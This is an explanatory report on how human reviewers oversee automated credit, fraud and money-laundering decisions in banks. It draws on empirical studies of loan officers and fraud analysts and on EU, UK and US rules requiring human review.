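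A human reviewer would probably not have corrected the overcharging of women on this platform, because no single file would have revealed it.

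## How checking duties change the behaviour of bank staff

Reviewers can also miss problems that are visible in a single file, because people work differently when they share responsibility for a decision with a model or a colleague. They may read less carefully, get tired, or refuse applicants to avoid blame. Staff who expect someone else to check their work may change what they report.

### Less attention as the model improves

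A reviewer who rarely finds a mistake has less reason to look for one. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modelled this problem mathematically and tested the model on recruiters, so his evidence comes from hiring, not lending.

In the model, a candidate is good with probability p. A machine gives each candidate a signal s between 0 and 1, and its precision is a. When a = 1 the signal is noise. As a rises, good candidates get signals closer to 1 and bad ones get signals closer to 0. The probability that a candidate with signal s is good is:

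P(good | s) = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can follow the machine or read the file, which always reveals the truth but takes effort. This effort, C, is measured as a share of the value of a correct decision. Reading is worth the effort only if the machine's prediction is uncertain enough, with a probability between C and 1 − C.

A more precise machine makes fewer mistakes on the files the recruiter skips, but the recruiter also skips more of them. If half the candidates are good and C is 0.1, the model gives these results:

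| Accuracy of the machine alone | Files the recruiter skips | Wrong decisions overall |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 59% | 1.6% |
| 96.9% | 90% | 0.7% |

With the second machine, the error rate on skipped files falls from 5% to 2.6%, but the recruiter skips three times as many, so more mistakes get through. The recruiter is still better off because the effort saved outweighs the extra mistakes. An employer who pays for the recruiter's time either way gets the extra mistakes without benefiting from the saved effort.

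The result assumes that reading a file reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua expects the same tension when readers make some mistakes, but the US car-loan experiment suggests that underwriters can perform worse than a fairly simple model. In that case, skipping the file may do no harm. The assumption also makes algorithm aversion look useful, because someone who underestimates the machine would read more files and never introduce a mistake by doing so.

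For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at an average of $40.25 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged whether 44 applicants had enough mathematical ability for a software job. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters to receive recommendations that were right always, about 85% of the time or about 75% of the time, or to receive none. He told them how accurate the recommendations were. The main results cover the last 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

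Recruiters with any of the three AIs did better than those without one. But those with the 75% AI did better than those with the 85% AI and spent longer on each application. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but not for the decisions alone, which a lender would care about most.

Recruiters who described themselves as experienced produced most of the effect. They did better than less experienced recruiters when the AI was 75% accurate, but worse when it was 85% accurate or perfect. With the perfect AI, recruiters could only make a mistake by rejecting correct advice, so some of what looks like inattention may have been algorithm aversion.

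The only remedy this experiment tested was a less accurate AI. A lender would be unwise to copy it, because a worse model makes more mistakes on the loans that nobody reviews. Dell'Acqua suggests stronger incentives and more engaging tasks but did not test either.

### Fatigue and the time of day

Attention can also vary over the working day. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, examined 26,501 decisions by 30 credit officers at a large bank in March 2016. Each decision was on a request for easier terms from a business struggling to repay a loan. The bank's system had already settled about 65,000 simpler requests automatically. The officers handled an average of 46 requests a day and approved 40% of them.

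Baer and Schnall adjusted for the size of the loan, the customer's credit rating, the individual officer and other factors. Before 11 a.m., officers approved a typical request 36.3% of the time. The rate then changed as follows:

| Time of decision | Change in approval rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 11:00–11:59 | −3.1 |
| 12:00–12:59 | −4.0 |
| 13:00–13:59 | −4.2 |
| 14:00–14:59 | −2.3 |
| 15:00–15:59 | +0.2 |
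| 16:00–16:59 | −0.8 |
| 17:00 or later | −3.8 |

Officers usually had lunch between 1 and 3 p.m., so the pattern fits the idea that they tire, recover during a break and tire again. If they had judged every request as they did before 11 a.m., they would have approved 569 more. Baer and Schnall estimate that 32 more borrowers would then have repaid, bringing the bank $509,023 in one month, or about $19 per request.

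That figure is probably too high. It rests on the assumption that approval caused approved borrowers to repay more often than others with similar recorded risk. But officers may have approved borrowers who looked more reliable for reasons missing from the data, and those borrowers might have repaid anyway. The calculation also doesn't deduct what easier terms cost the bank. About 40% of the 569 borrowers repaid without easier terms, so the bank would have given them to some 230 customers who did not need them. A few large loans could also account for much of the total. At the average estimated gain in the chance of repayment, one loan of $1.7 million would add about $95,000.

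Explanations other than fatigue are also possible. An earlier study reported a similar pattern among Israeli parole judges, and critics replied that the order of the cases or the time each one took could have produced it. Baer and Schnall checked both explanations. The bank's software gave officers their requests in sequence, and borrowers whose requests came up around midday repaid about as often as the rest. Refusals took 1.7 minutes less than approvals, but adjusting for this barely changed the results.

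The researchers did not know when each officer took a break, so they couldn't show that breaks restored the approval rate. Counter-offers also appear as refusals in the data. If officers made more counter-offers around midday, they may have been working harder on those cases instead of choosing the easy answer.

Overloaded officers can also approve loans they should have refused. *Making Sense of Soft Information* reports that loans approved on busy days performed worse the more the officer had relied on soft information. A one-standard-deviation increase in soft information was associated with a rise of about 10% in the probability that the lender wrote the loan off. The officers in Zhejiang also did worse at busy times.

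Baer and Schnall recommend short breaks, training and small rewards for sustained effort, but did not test these measures on credit officers. A bank could test breaks cheaply by giving them to officers at random times and comparing decisions made just before and just after each break.

### Inflated ratings and the second approver

At many banks, a second person, often from the risk department, must approve a loan officer's decision. Loan officers know this and can prepare the file accordingly. In *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) studied 10,568 ratings that 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks gave to small businesses. A model first rated each business from 1 (riskiest) to 8 (safest), using the business's accounts and the officer's answers to seven questions on matters such as the quality of management. The officer could override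 this rating but had to give reasons.

More than three-quarters of the proposed ratings then needed approval from a credit officer, who could change them. The loan officers' pay or promotion depended partly on how much they lent, while the credit officers' did not.

When a rating needed approval, loan officers proposed one about 0.2 notches higher, equivalent to an extra notch for one customer in five. Credit officers reversed only about one in eight of the one-notch increases. On average, loan officers' judgment raised the final rating by 0.16 notches when someone checked it and by 0.06 when nobody did, so the check seems to have made ratings slightly more generous.

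Credit officers were more likely to reverse an override than an inflated answer to one of the seven questions, because inflated answers are harder to dispute. Experienced loan officers inflated their answers more, while less experienced ones relied more on overrides.

At two of the banks, Brown and colleagues could compare ratings with later defaults. When loan officers had rated customers more favourably than their accounts suggested, those customers defaulted less often, whether or not the rating needed approval. The credit officers' corrections did not help predict default. But there were only 161 defaults among 3,889 ratings, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from the corrections.

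The evidence of rating inflation also comes mostly from comparing banks with each other, because most banks required approval either for nearly every rating or for almost none. At the one bank with a good mix of ratings that did and didn't need approval, the inflation was about half as large and not statistically significant after adjusting for the loan officer's experience and gender.

### Why a second approval can still reduce defaults

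*Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) found a large benefit from second approval in a study of 76,372 mortgage applications at a major European bank from 2008 to 2011. Loan officers, whose pay rose with the amount they lent, could approve safer applications themselves. Riskier ones needed the agreement of a risk manager on a fixed salary, and in May 2009 the bank extended this rule to more applications.

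Among people who borrowed 90 to 100% of their home's value, 4.4% of those with a rating of 5 defaulted within two years, compared with 2.5% of those with a rating of 6. A 6 is the worse rating, but the rule required a risk manager to approve those loans, while a 5 was just good enough to avoid this check. There was no such drop before May 2009, when loan officers could approve both groups. Berg estimates that the second approval reduced defaults by about 2.8 percentage points in this part of the market. Comparing applications before and after the rule changed gave a similar proportional reduction. The published version, Berg (2015), also reports that defaults fell by more than half.

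Some loan officers changed application details to keep applications from going to the risk department. The bank's system had stored their original entries, so Berg could sort applications by those instead. Doing so lowered the estimated reduction only from 3.3 to 2.9 points.

Risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw. Refusing the other 20% would cut a default rate of 5% to 2.5% only if 15% of the refused applicants would have defaulted. Berg uses the 15% figure to argue that the refused loans would have lost money, but the formula in his paper gives 10%, because it assumes that a third of loans drop out. At either rate, 85 to 90 of every 100 refused applicants would not have defaulted within two years, so most of the refusals look like false rejections.

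The refused applicants may have been somewhat less risky than they appear if the prospect of a check also made loan officers more selective. In slides for a conference in Chicago, Berg compares the risk manager to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who knows no more about a proposed saint than anyone else but has a different incentive. Candidates rarely fail, because the advocate's presence discourages weak proposals. DeYoung (2014) discussed the study at the same conference in *Session on "Risk Management"*, calling the results large and robust but wanting to learn more about what explained them.

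The Swiss and German-led studies conflict less than they seem to. Brown and colleagues tested whether corrections made ratings more accurate, while Berg tested whether requiring approval reduced defaults. The approvers also had different information. A risk manager can see from a mortgage file that the buyers of an old house haven't budgeted for repairs, even if the loan officer would prefer to ignore the problem. A Swiss credit officer had little basis for disputing a loan officer's opinion of a firm's management. A second approval is therefore probably most useful when the approver can verify the information in the file and has no stake in the volume of lending.

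Replacing the approver with a fixed cut-off doesn't stop strategic reporting. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied loan officers whose pay depended on volume and whose bank based lending on hard information alone. The officers often entered an application several times until it passed the cut-off, and loans that took more attempts were more likely to default. According to *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, these volume incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

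Researchers have tested some remedies for this. Brown and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewarding commercial loan officers for the quality of their loans, not just the number, led them to put more effort into screening and reduced credit risk. They and Berg also cite a study of banks that rotate loan officers. Officers who have handled a borrower for years may hesitate to report bad news because it reflects badly on their earlier decisions, and a successor has less reason to hide it.

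### Telling a committee that a score is coming

Another tested remedy makes it harder for a loan officer to withhold information. *The Information and Agency Effects of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2012) describes a study at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small loans to small businesses. A committee of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two colleagues decides on each application. If the committee can't decide, it passes the case to a senior manager or sends the officer back for more information.

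The researchers randomly divided applications at eight branches into three groups. Committees received a credit score at the start, only after making a provisional decision, or not at all. The score was calculated from information already in the application file.

Committees without a score spent an average of 4.7 minutes on an application and reached a decision in 89% of cases. Committees that had a score from the start spent 37 seconds longer and reached a decision 3.3 percentage points more often, though this last increase was only weakly significant. Having the score did not make committees think less, perhaps because it showed a risk of default without recommending a decision.

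Committees made more decisions when they knew they would receive a score, and about 75% of the increase came before they saw it. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the loan officer, who knows the applicant best, had less to gain from holding back information that the score might reveal. The whole committee may also have tried harder because it expected its judgment to be compared with the score. Either explanation supports asking people to commit to a provisional decision before they see the score.

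The benefit was mainly that senior managers saved time. Default rates did not change significantly, and the bank did not make noticeably more loans in the short run. A later version, *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015), also reports that scores made lending more profitable. The experiment doesn't show whether a provisional decision would keep reviewers alert after years of working with a very accurate model.

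### Blame and defensive refusals

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. She developed the idea from accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. In a bank, the equivalent would be an employee who must sign off hundreds of recommendations a day without time to examine them, and whose name is on the file when a borrower defaults.

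Refusing a loan can protect such an employee, because a false rejection rarely leaves a record. The lender in the earlier example breaks even at a default risk of about 13%. If its reviewer weighs blame for a default 50 times as heavily as praise for a good loan, the reviewer does best to refuse anyone with a default risk above 1 in 51, or about 2%. Reviewers who set the loan's price can protect themselves by charging more instead.

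Fear of blame doesn't always lead reviewers to refuse loans, because a bad loan is easier to defend if the model clearly recommended it. Reviewers are therefore more likely to refuse loans to protect themselves when the model gives no clear answer, or when their only real power is to stop a loan. Approval targets like those in Zhejiang can also discourage refusals.

The closest evidence from lending comes from the mortgage bank Berg studied. When too many loans defaulted, people there blamed risk management, not the loan officers. The bank limited excessive refusals through an implicit understanding that risk managers would accept a certain share of applications. This suggests the bank recognised the risk of excessive refusals, but Berg did not measure what would have happened without the understanding. The risk managers also had real authority, so they were not in a moral crumple zone.

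Baer and Schnall found that senior credit officers approved more requests than junior ones, which could mean that junior staff had more to fear from a mistake. But complex cases went to senior officers, so the two groups judged different requests. None of these studies isolates how often bank reviewers with little power refuse applicants to avoid blame, or tests a remedy. A bank could approve a small random share of the applications its reviewers want to refuse, which would at least show how many of those borrowers repay.

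### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Automation may also leave banks with fewer people who can review a loan well. New credit staff presumably learn partly from routine applications, and if a bank automates those, beginners are left with the difficult ones. The system handled about two-thirds of requests at the bank that Baer and Schnall studied. Experienced staff may lose practice if they mostly confirm a model's decisions.

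The evidence that relying too much on machines can erode bank reviewers' skills is thin. Dell'Acqua supports the general claim with research on robotic surgery, but a surgeon's manual training is a poor guide to credit analysis. Naked Capitalism's *Why Getting Rid of Loan Officers Hurt Banks and the Economy* (2014) argues that US banks stopped training credit officers and largely abandoned small-business lending as they came to rely on credit scores. This blog post does not measure whether reviewers became less accurate.

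It is also unclear how much experience helps. In Dell'Acqua's study, experienced recruiters benefited more from a mediocre AI but less from a good one. Loan officers in the Swiss banks seem to have learned from experience which parts of a rating they could inflate unnoticed. Berg found that risk-department approval reduced defaults by about as much whether the loan officer was experienced or not, but he did not examine the risk managers' experience.

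To find out whether automation erodes reviewers' skills, a bank would need to give staff the same kind of test files before automation and at intervals afterwards, without showing them the model's output. It could then give some of them regular practice on routine applications and see whether their judgment declines less than their colleagues'. No bank study described here included either test.

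## Human review of fraud and money-laundering alerts

Analysts who check alerts about possible fraud or money laundering get plenty of practice, but most of the cases they see are false alarms. An alert can also hold up an innocent customer's money, so analysts have to be quick as well as accurate.

### From a model's score to a decision

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large online retailer handles card payments. A model scores each purchase from 0 to 1,000. The retailer's system approves purchases that score under 500, about 82% of the total, and declines those that score above 617, about 3%. Analysts review the purchases in between, plus some that separate rules pick out. They see the addresses, the items, the buyer's device and the card's history. They can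 approve the purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer.

A bank that receives an alert about a transfer can release the payment, refuse it, or hold it while staff call the customer. Money-laundering alerts often concern a pattern of payments that have already gone through. If an analyst finds no innocent explanation, the bank reports its suspicion to the authorities and may freeze or close the account.

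A customer may never learn why a payment was delayed. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), firms must not explain a delay to the customer if doing so would unlawfully tip off a suspect. An innocent customer who isn't told the reason won't know which document to send to clear up the matter.

### Why most alerts are false

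Even a good model produces mostly false alerts when the crime is rare. The share of alerts that are correct is:

p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the share of payments that are fraudulent, d is the share of fraudulent payments the model flags, and f is the share of legitimate payments it flags. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent, and can choose between two alert thresholds:

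| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Legitimate payments flagged | 1,000 (0.1%) | 3,000 (0.3%) |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 7.4% | 2.9% |
| Analysts needed | 60 | 172 |

At the higher threshold, the model clears 99.9% of legitimate payments, but about 93% of its alerts are false. The staff numbers are based on 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per analyst a day, as in a hypothetical calculation in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026).

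In authorised push payment scams, a fraudster tricks the victim into sending the money. RPC's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), an official review of a UK government impact assessment, reports an industry estimate that 2.7 to 16.4 million payments, apparently per year, would raise a potential alert for such scams. An earlier draft of the assessment gave 16 to 27 million because of a spreadsheet error.

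Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, counted about 35,000 scam payments a month after October 2024, or 420,000 a year. Even if every scam payment had raised an alert, only 16% of alerts would have been correct on the lower estimate of alert numbers, and under 3% on the higher one. The true shares could be higher, because the count seems to leave out scams that banks stopped.

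Fixed rules for detecting money laundering also produce many false alarms. In a test in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), such rules found 78% of the truly suspicious alerts, but only 18% of the alerts they escalated were suspicious.

Better models can raise the share of alerts that prove useful. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. After the system went into use, that share rose from 61% to 89%, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. Useful alerts therefore rose from about 129 to 269 a month, and false ones fell from about 82 to 33.

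A model can be right about most of its alerts and still miss most of the crime if it flags only the most obvious cases. The model in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* found only about 3.8% of the laundering at the strict setting that kept the workload manageable. Tips, audits and information from other institutions would have to reveal the rest.

### When alerts outnumber analysts

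Suppose the bank in the example has 60 analysts and lowers its threshold without hiring more. It now gets 3,090 alerts a day, but the analysts can still read only 1,080. The backlog grows by 2,010 a day and passes 40,000 within three weeks.

The bank may then catch less fraud than before. If the analysts read alerts in order of arrival, they find about 31 fraudulent payments a day, many of them after the money has gone, compared with 80 at the higher threshold. Hiring enough analysts would solve this but would be expensive. With enough analysts, the lower threshold catches ten more fraudulent payments a day than the higher one but adds 2,000 false alerts, so each extra catch takes about 67 hours of analysts' time.

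The FCA fined the online bank Monzo £21 million for poor controls against financial crime, the regulator's tenth such fine on a bank in four years. Part of the problem was human review. The FCA found that Monzo had not given staff adequate guidance on investigating alerts, and that people without enough experience or training performed key monitoring tasks. More analysts would not have fixed this unless the bank had also trained them.

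According to the FCA (2024), Metro Bank failed to monitor over 60 million transactions, worth more than £51 billion, after introducing an automated system in June 2016. The system never checked these transactions, so it raised no alerts about them for analysts to review. The bank later had to go back through many of the transactions, a task it finished only in 2022, and the FCA fined it £16 million.

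The law firm Shoosmiths' summary, *FCA fines Metro Bank for financial crime failings*, adds that the bank's remedial work led to 153 reports of suspicious activity and 43 account closure notices. That is about one report for every 390,000 transactions the bank had missed. The true rate of suspicious transactions may be higher, since one report can cover several transactions and the bank may not have reviewed all the transactions it missed.

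Both banks were fined for monitoring too little. A bank that wants to avoid such a fine has reason to lower its alert threshold, which would delay more innocent customers.

### The UK rule on delaying payments

Since 30 October 2024, UK payment firms have been allowed to delay a suspicious outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after the order. The previous limit was the end of the next business day. To use the extra time, a firm needs reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has acted fraudulently or dishonestly. The FCA says these grounds must rest on objective facts and that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious.

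The firm may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the recipient's bank. It must send the money as soon as it establishes that it should. It must also tell the payer about the delay and the reason for it by the end of the next business day, unless the law forbids this.

The rule doesn't require a person to review the payment, but the FCA thinks firms will probably need staff whom customers can reach by phone or in a branch. Talking to customers matters because some victims trust the fraudster more than the bank. Respondents to the FCA's consultation pointed out that if a bank refuses the payment, such a victim may send the money through another firm.

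Victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise what has happened, according to the banks' trade body, UK Finance. An employee who convinces a typical victim that it is a scam after the second payment could prevent seven or eight more.

The government's assessment put the rule's total net benefit at £87.7 million. Payment firms would get £86.3 million of this, because they would have fewer scam victims to reimburse. Customers would get the other £1.4 million by avoiding the excess of up to £100 that firms can deduct from a refund. The £1.4 million probably understates customers' gain. Frontier Economics found that victims got back only about 65% of their losses by value after reimbursement became mandatory, so preventing a scam often saves the victim more than £100.

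The assessment discusses delays to legitimate payments as a risk but subtracts nothing from its total for the people who have to wait. A payer can recover interest and charges that result directly from the delay, such as a late fee on a credit card. The firm doesn't have to compensate them for wider losses, such as a missed investment.

There is little public data on how the rule has worked. The RPC rated the government's plan for monitoring it as weak. The FCA expects firms to record the value of each delayed payment, the reason for the delay, how long it lasted, whether the payment eventually went through and whether the payer was vulnerable. But at first the FCA planned to collect data only through its normal supervision of firms.

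The evaluation of the UK's scam policies covered mandatory reimbursement, not the delay rule, so it doesn't fill the gap. In its technical report, Frontier Economics says that firms described more warnings, delays and freezes, but the firms gave no comparable figures on how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate. One firm said it held more payments at first but later resolved cases faster and stopped fewer genuine payments.

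Reimbursement itself seems to have saved more money than it cost. Frontier Economics estimates that the value of scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, while firms' other costs rose by £44 to £56 million. The policy applied to all firms at once, so the evaluation can't isolate its effect. UK Finance objects that the figures under-report scams that victims discover late.

The resulting net benefit of £17 to £29 million also leaves out the inconvenience to customers. If a wrongly held payment costs the customer £10 in time and trouble, 1.7 to 2.9 million such payments a year would cancel the benefit. Without data on holds, we can't tell how close the UK is to that number.

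### Missed fraud and wrongly held payments

A missed fraud is often irreversible, because a transfer can arrive almost immediately and money mules can quickly pass the money on. Reimbursement moves the loss from the victim to the payment firms, and it doesn't cover every case. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that about 58,400 of the 86,500 claims in the first quarter of 2026 qualified. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days.

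A customer may suffer harm before the bank lifts a hold. A payment firm told Frontier Economics that delays could stop a business from paying its staff. A consumer organisation described a customer who could hardly leave home and depended on online banking. A frozen account could leave someone like that with no way to pay for food.

Frontier Economics sees a limited risk of customers losing access to banking. It relies partly on large firms' statements that they had not changed their procedures much, which is weak evidence about smaller firms. The UK's financial ombudsman also reported relatively few complaints about delays, although some customers may not know they can complain.

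Payment firms bear much of the cost of a missed scam but little of the harm from a wrongful hold. The sending and receiving firms split the reimbursement equally, so a £2,000 scam costs the sending firm £1,000. If a check costs that firm £5 and always reveals a scam, the firm saves money by holding any £2,000 payment with more than a 0.5% chance of being a scam. Of the payments at that threshold, 199 in every 200 are legitimate. The requirement that firms have reasonable grounds for a hold is meant to prevent this, but it protects customers only if somebody checks whether firms follow it.

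### Experiments with fraud analysts

Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, has run two experiments on how its model's output affects analysts. Six of the seven researchers on the first worked at Feedzai, as did four of the nine on the second. The other five were at Carnegie Mellon University. Both experiments used the same three professional analysts and real purchases from the online retailer described above.

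In the first experiment, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021) showed the analysts the purchase data alone, then added the model's score, and finally added explanations listing the six factors that had most affected the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues later repeated the experiment with changes.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, first experiment | Time, first experiment | Accuracy, second experiment | Time, second experiment |
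|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s |
| Data, score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 43.0–50.3 s | 80.9–83.2% | 57.7–67.3 s |

The score made analysts faster in both experiments, but it reduced their accuracy in the first and increased it in the second. One likely reason is that half of the purchases in the first experiment were fraudulent, compared with a realistic 15% in the second. Analysts who are used to approving most purchases will make many more mistakes when half of those they review are fraudulent.

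Accuracy is also a poor measure here. In the second experiment, an analyst who approved every purchase would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore estimated what each mistake cost the retailer. They set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the purchase price, partly because lax checks attract more fraudsters. They set the cost of a wrongly declined purchase at 0.8 times its price, assuming a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much. With these costs, the retailer should decline a purchase when the probability of fraud exceeds 0.8 / (0.8 + 3), or about 21%.

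By this measure, the analysts' mistakes cost 9.5% of the possible revenue without the score and 8.9% with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Approving everything would have cost about 13% if fraudulent and legitimate purchases had similar prices. The analysts were therefore worth having, although they caught only about half of the frauds with or without the score. The estimate covers only the retailer's losses, not the trouble caused to customers whose purchases were wrongly declined.

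Most of the time saved in the second experiment comes from the researchers' assumption that each case an analyst passed to a senior colleague took ten extra minutes. The score reduced the share of such cases from 5.9% to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per case. Practice may explain some of the rest, because the analysts always worked without the score first.

Explanations slowed the analysts down and did not significantly improve their decisions. They also made the analysts more confident, which could be harmful if it discourages them from asking for help. Explanations made of randomly chosen factors led to similar results. In Lu's experiments on loans, by contrast, explanations helped evaluators. Fraud analysts have only about a minute per case, which may be too little time to find a contradiction in the reasons a model gives. Three analysts are too few for either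 experiment to settle the question.

### Closing low-risk alerts automatically

If most alerts are false, a bank could save a lot of work by letting software close the ones that look harmless. Staff at the European Banking Authority accept extensive automation in fraud detection but want banks to keep some human oversight, according to The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*. Among other things, they worry about false alerts, which automatic closure could reduce.

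There is little direct evidence that closing alerts automatically is safe. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of anti-laundering technology, cites a study in which AI models produced 30% fewer false alerts than traditional rules. That finding supports using a better model to raise alerts, but it doesn't show how many real cases a bank would miss by closing alerts without human review.

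Language models seem a poor choice for reviewing alerts on their own. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* finds that they aren't competitive by themselves at predicting which alerts are suspicious. It also identifies risks such as wrong amounts, citations of policies that don't exist and stated facts that don't appear in the evidence. If a model closed an alert because of such a mistake, the file would contain a convincing but false justification.

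Alerts involving little money can also be risky. Analysts who used the system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* said that accounts flagged for suspicious behaviour often showed harmful activity within a few weeks, even if little money had moved at first. They preferred to monitor such accounts briefly, which takes less work than a full investigation and is safer than closing the alert.

A bank that closes alerts automatically can have analysts review a random sample. Suppose software closes 10,000 alerts, and analysts review 300 of them and find nothing suspicious. The bank can then be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the closed alerts were suspicious, which still allows for almost 100 missed cases. At 20 minutes per alert, reviewing the sample takes 100 hours, while reviewing all 10,000 would take more than 3,300. The 95% figure assumes that analysts recognise every suspicious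 case in the sample, but those in the second Feedzai experiment missed about half of the frauds.

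## Rules that require human review, and where risk moves when firms comply

European law gives banks more freedom to let software close fraud alerts than to let it refuse loans. But few rules require a person to decide every loan application. Most either let refused applicants ask for human review or require lenders to have people who can overrule or test their models.

### The right to ask for a person

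Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may automate such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the applicant explicitly consents. A lender that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

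In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court (the CJEU) considered lenders that rely on a score produced by another company. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after the credit agency Schufa gave it negative information about her. She asked Schufa to share her data and erase entries she considered wrong. Schufa told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

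The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refuse a consumer whose score is too low. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if no applicant invokes it.

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Firms can now automate most significant decisions if they inform the person, let them respond to and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The safeguards apply when a decision has no "meaningful" human involvement.

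California's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover lending. Consumers can opt out of automation unless the business offers an appeal to a person with the power to change the decision. The rules don't apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the result. California's privacy law also exempts data covered by a federal financial privacy law, so much ordinary bank lending falls outside these rules.

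According to Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), a Colorado law will cover automated decisions about individuals, including loan decisions, from 1 January 2027. With some exceptions, it will give those individuals the right to receive an explanation, correct data and obtain human review.

### Credit scoring under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the maker of such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and reverse the output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the firm that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

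A lender can comply with Article 14 while an AI system decides most loan applications alone, provided that the people overseeing the system are able to step in. The article's requirement that two people verify a result before anyone acts on it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed their start for credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as reported by the National Law Review and in a timeline by the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank. According to the preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national authorities were late.

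Under the amendment, firms also no longer have to ensure that their staff, including reviewers, understand AI well enough. They only have to take measures that support such understanding. Firms that use high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A lender might use this data to check whether its approvals differ by ethnic group, which is otherwise hard to do.

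The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help firms identify high-risk systems. According to the law firm William Fry's summary of the position on finance, a system whose main purpose is to detect fraud is not high-risk. Anti-money-laundering systems ordinarily aren't either, unless the bank also intends to use them to judge creditworthiness. The AI Act's oversight duties therefore do not cover most of the alerts that can hold up a customer's money.

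### What bank supervisors expect

Supervisors can ask for more than the law requires. Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority, said in a 2026 interview carried by The Business Times that people should check AI credit assessments at many points in the process, not only at the end. She added that the more complex the model, the more human control a bank needs to explain the results. Her remarks are not binding, but the authority has been meeting national supervisors to make sure banks provide adequate oversight.

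An early check can catch mistakes that a late one misses, such as the missing severance pay in the German example. But splitting a 30-minute review into three ten-minute checks by different people may make an application wait in three queues, even though the lender's wage costs don't rise.

US supervisors focus more on models than on individual loans. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (letter SR 26-2) replaced both the guidance that US banking agencies had used since 2011 and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

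The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* expects banks to have their models challenged by people with the expertise, independence and influence to get them changed. It does not require those people to examine individual applications. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the previous guidance applied to all banks, according to the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, but they can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

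SR 26-2 excludes AI agents and generative AI, such as language models that draft credit memos. Legal 500 points out that other rules still apply to these tools. For example, when US law requires a lender to state its reasons for refusing credit, the lender must give the specific principal reasons, whatever technology it used. The consultancy CRA reports in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) that the agencies plan to ask for information about generative AI and agents.

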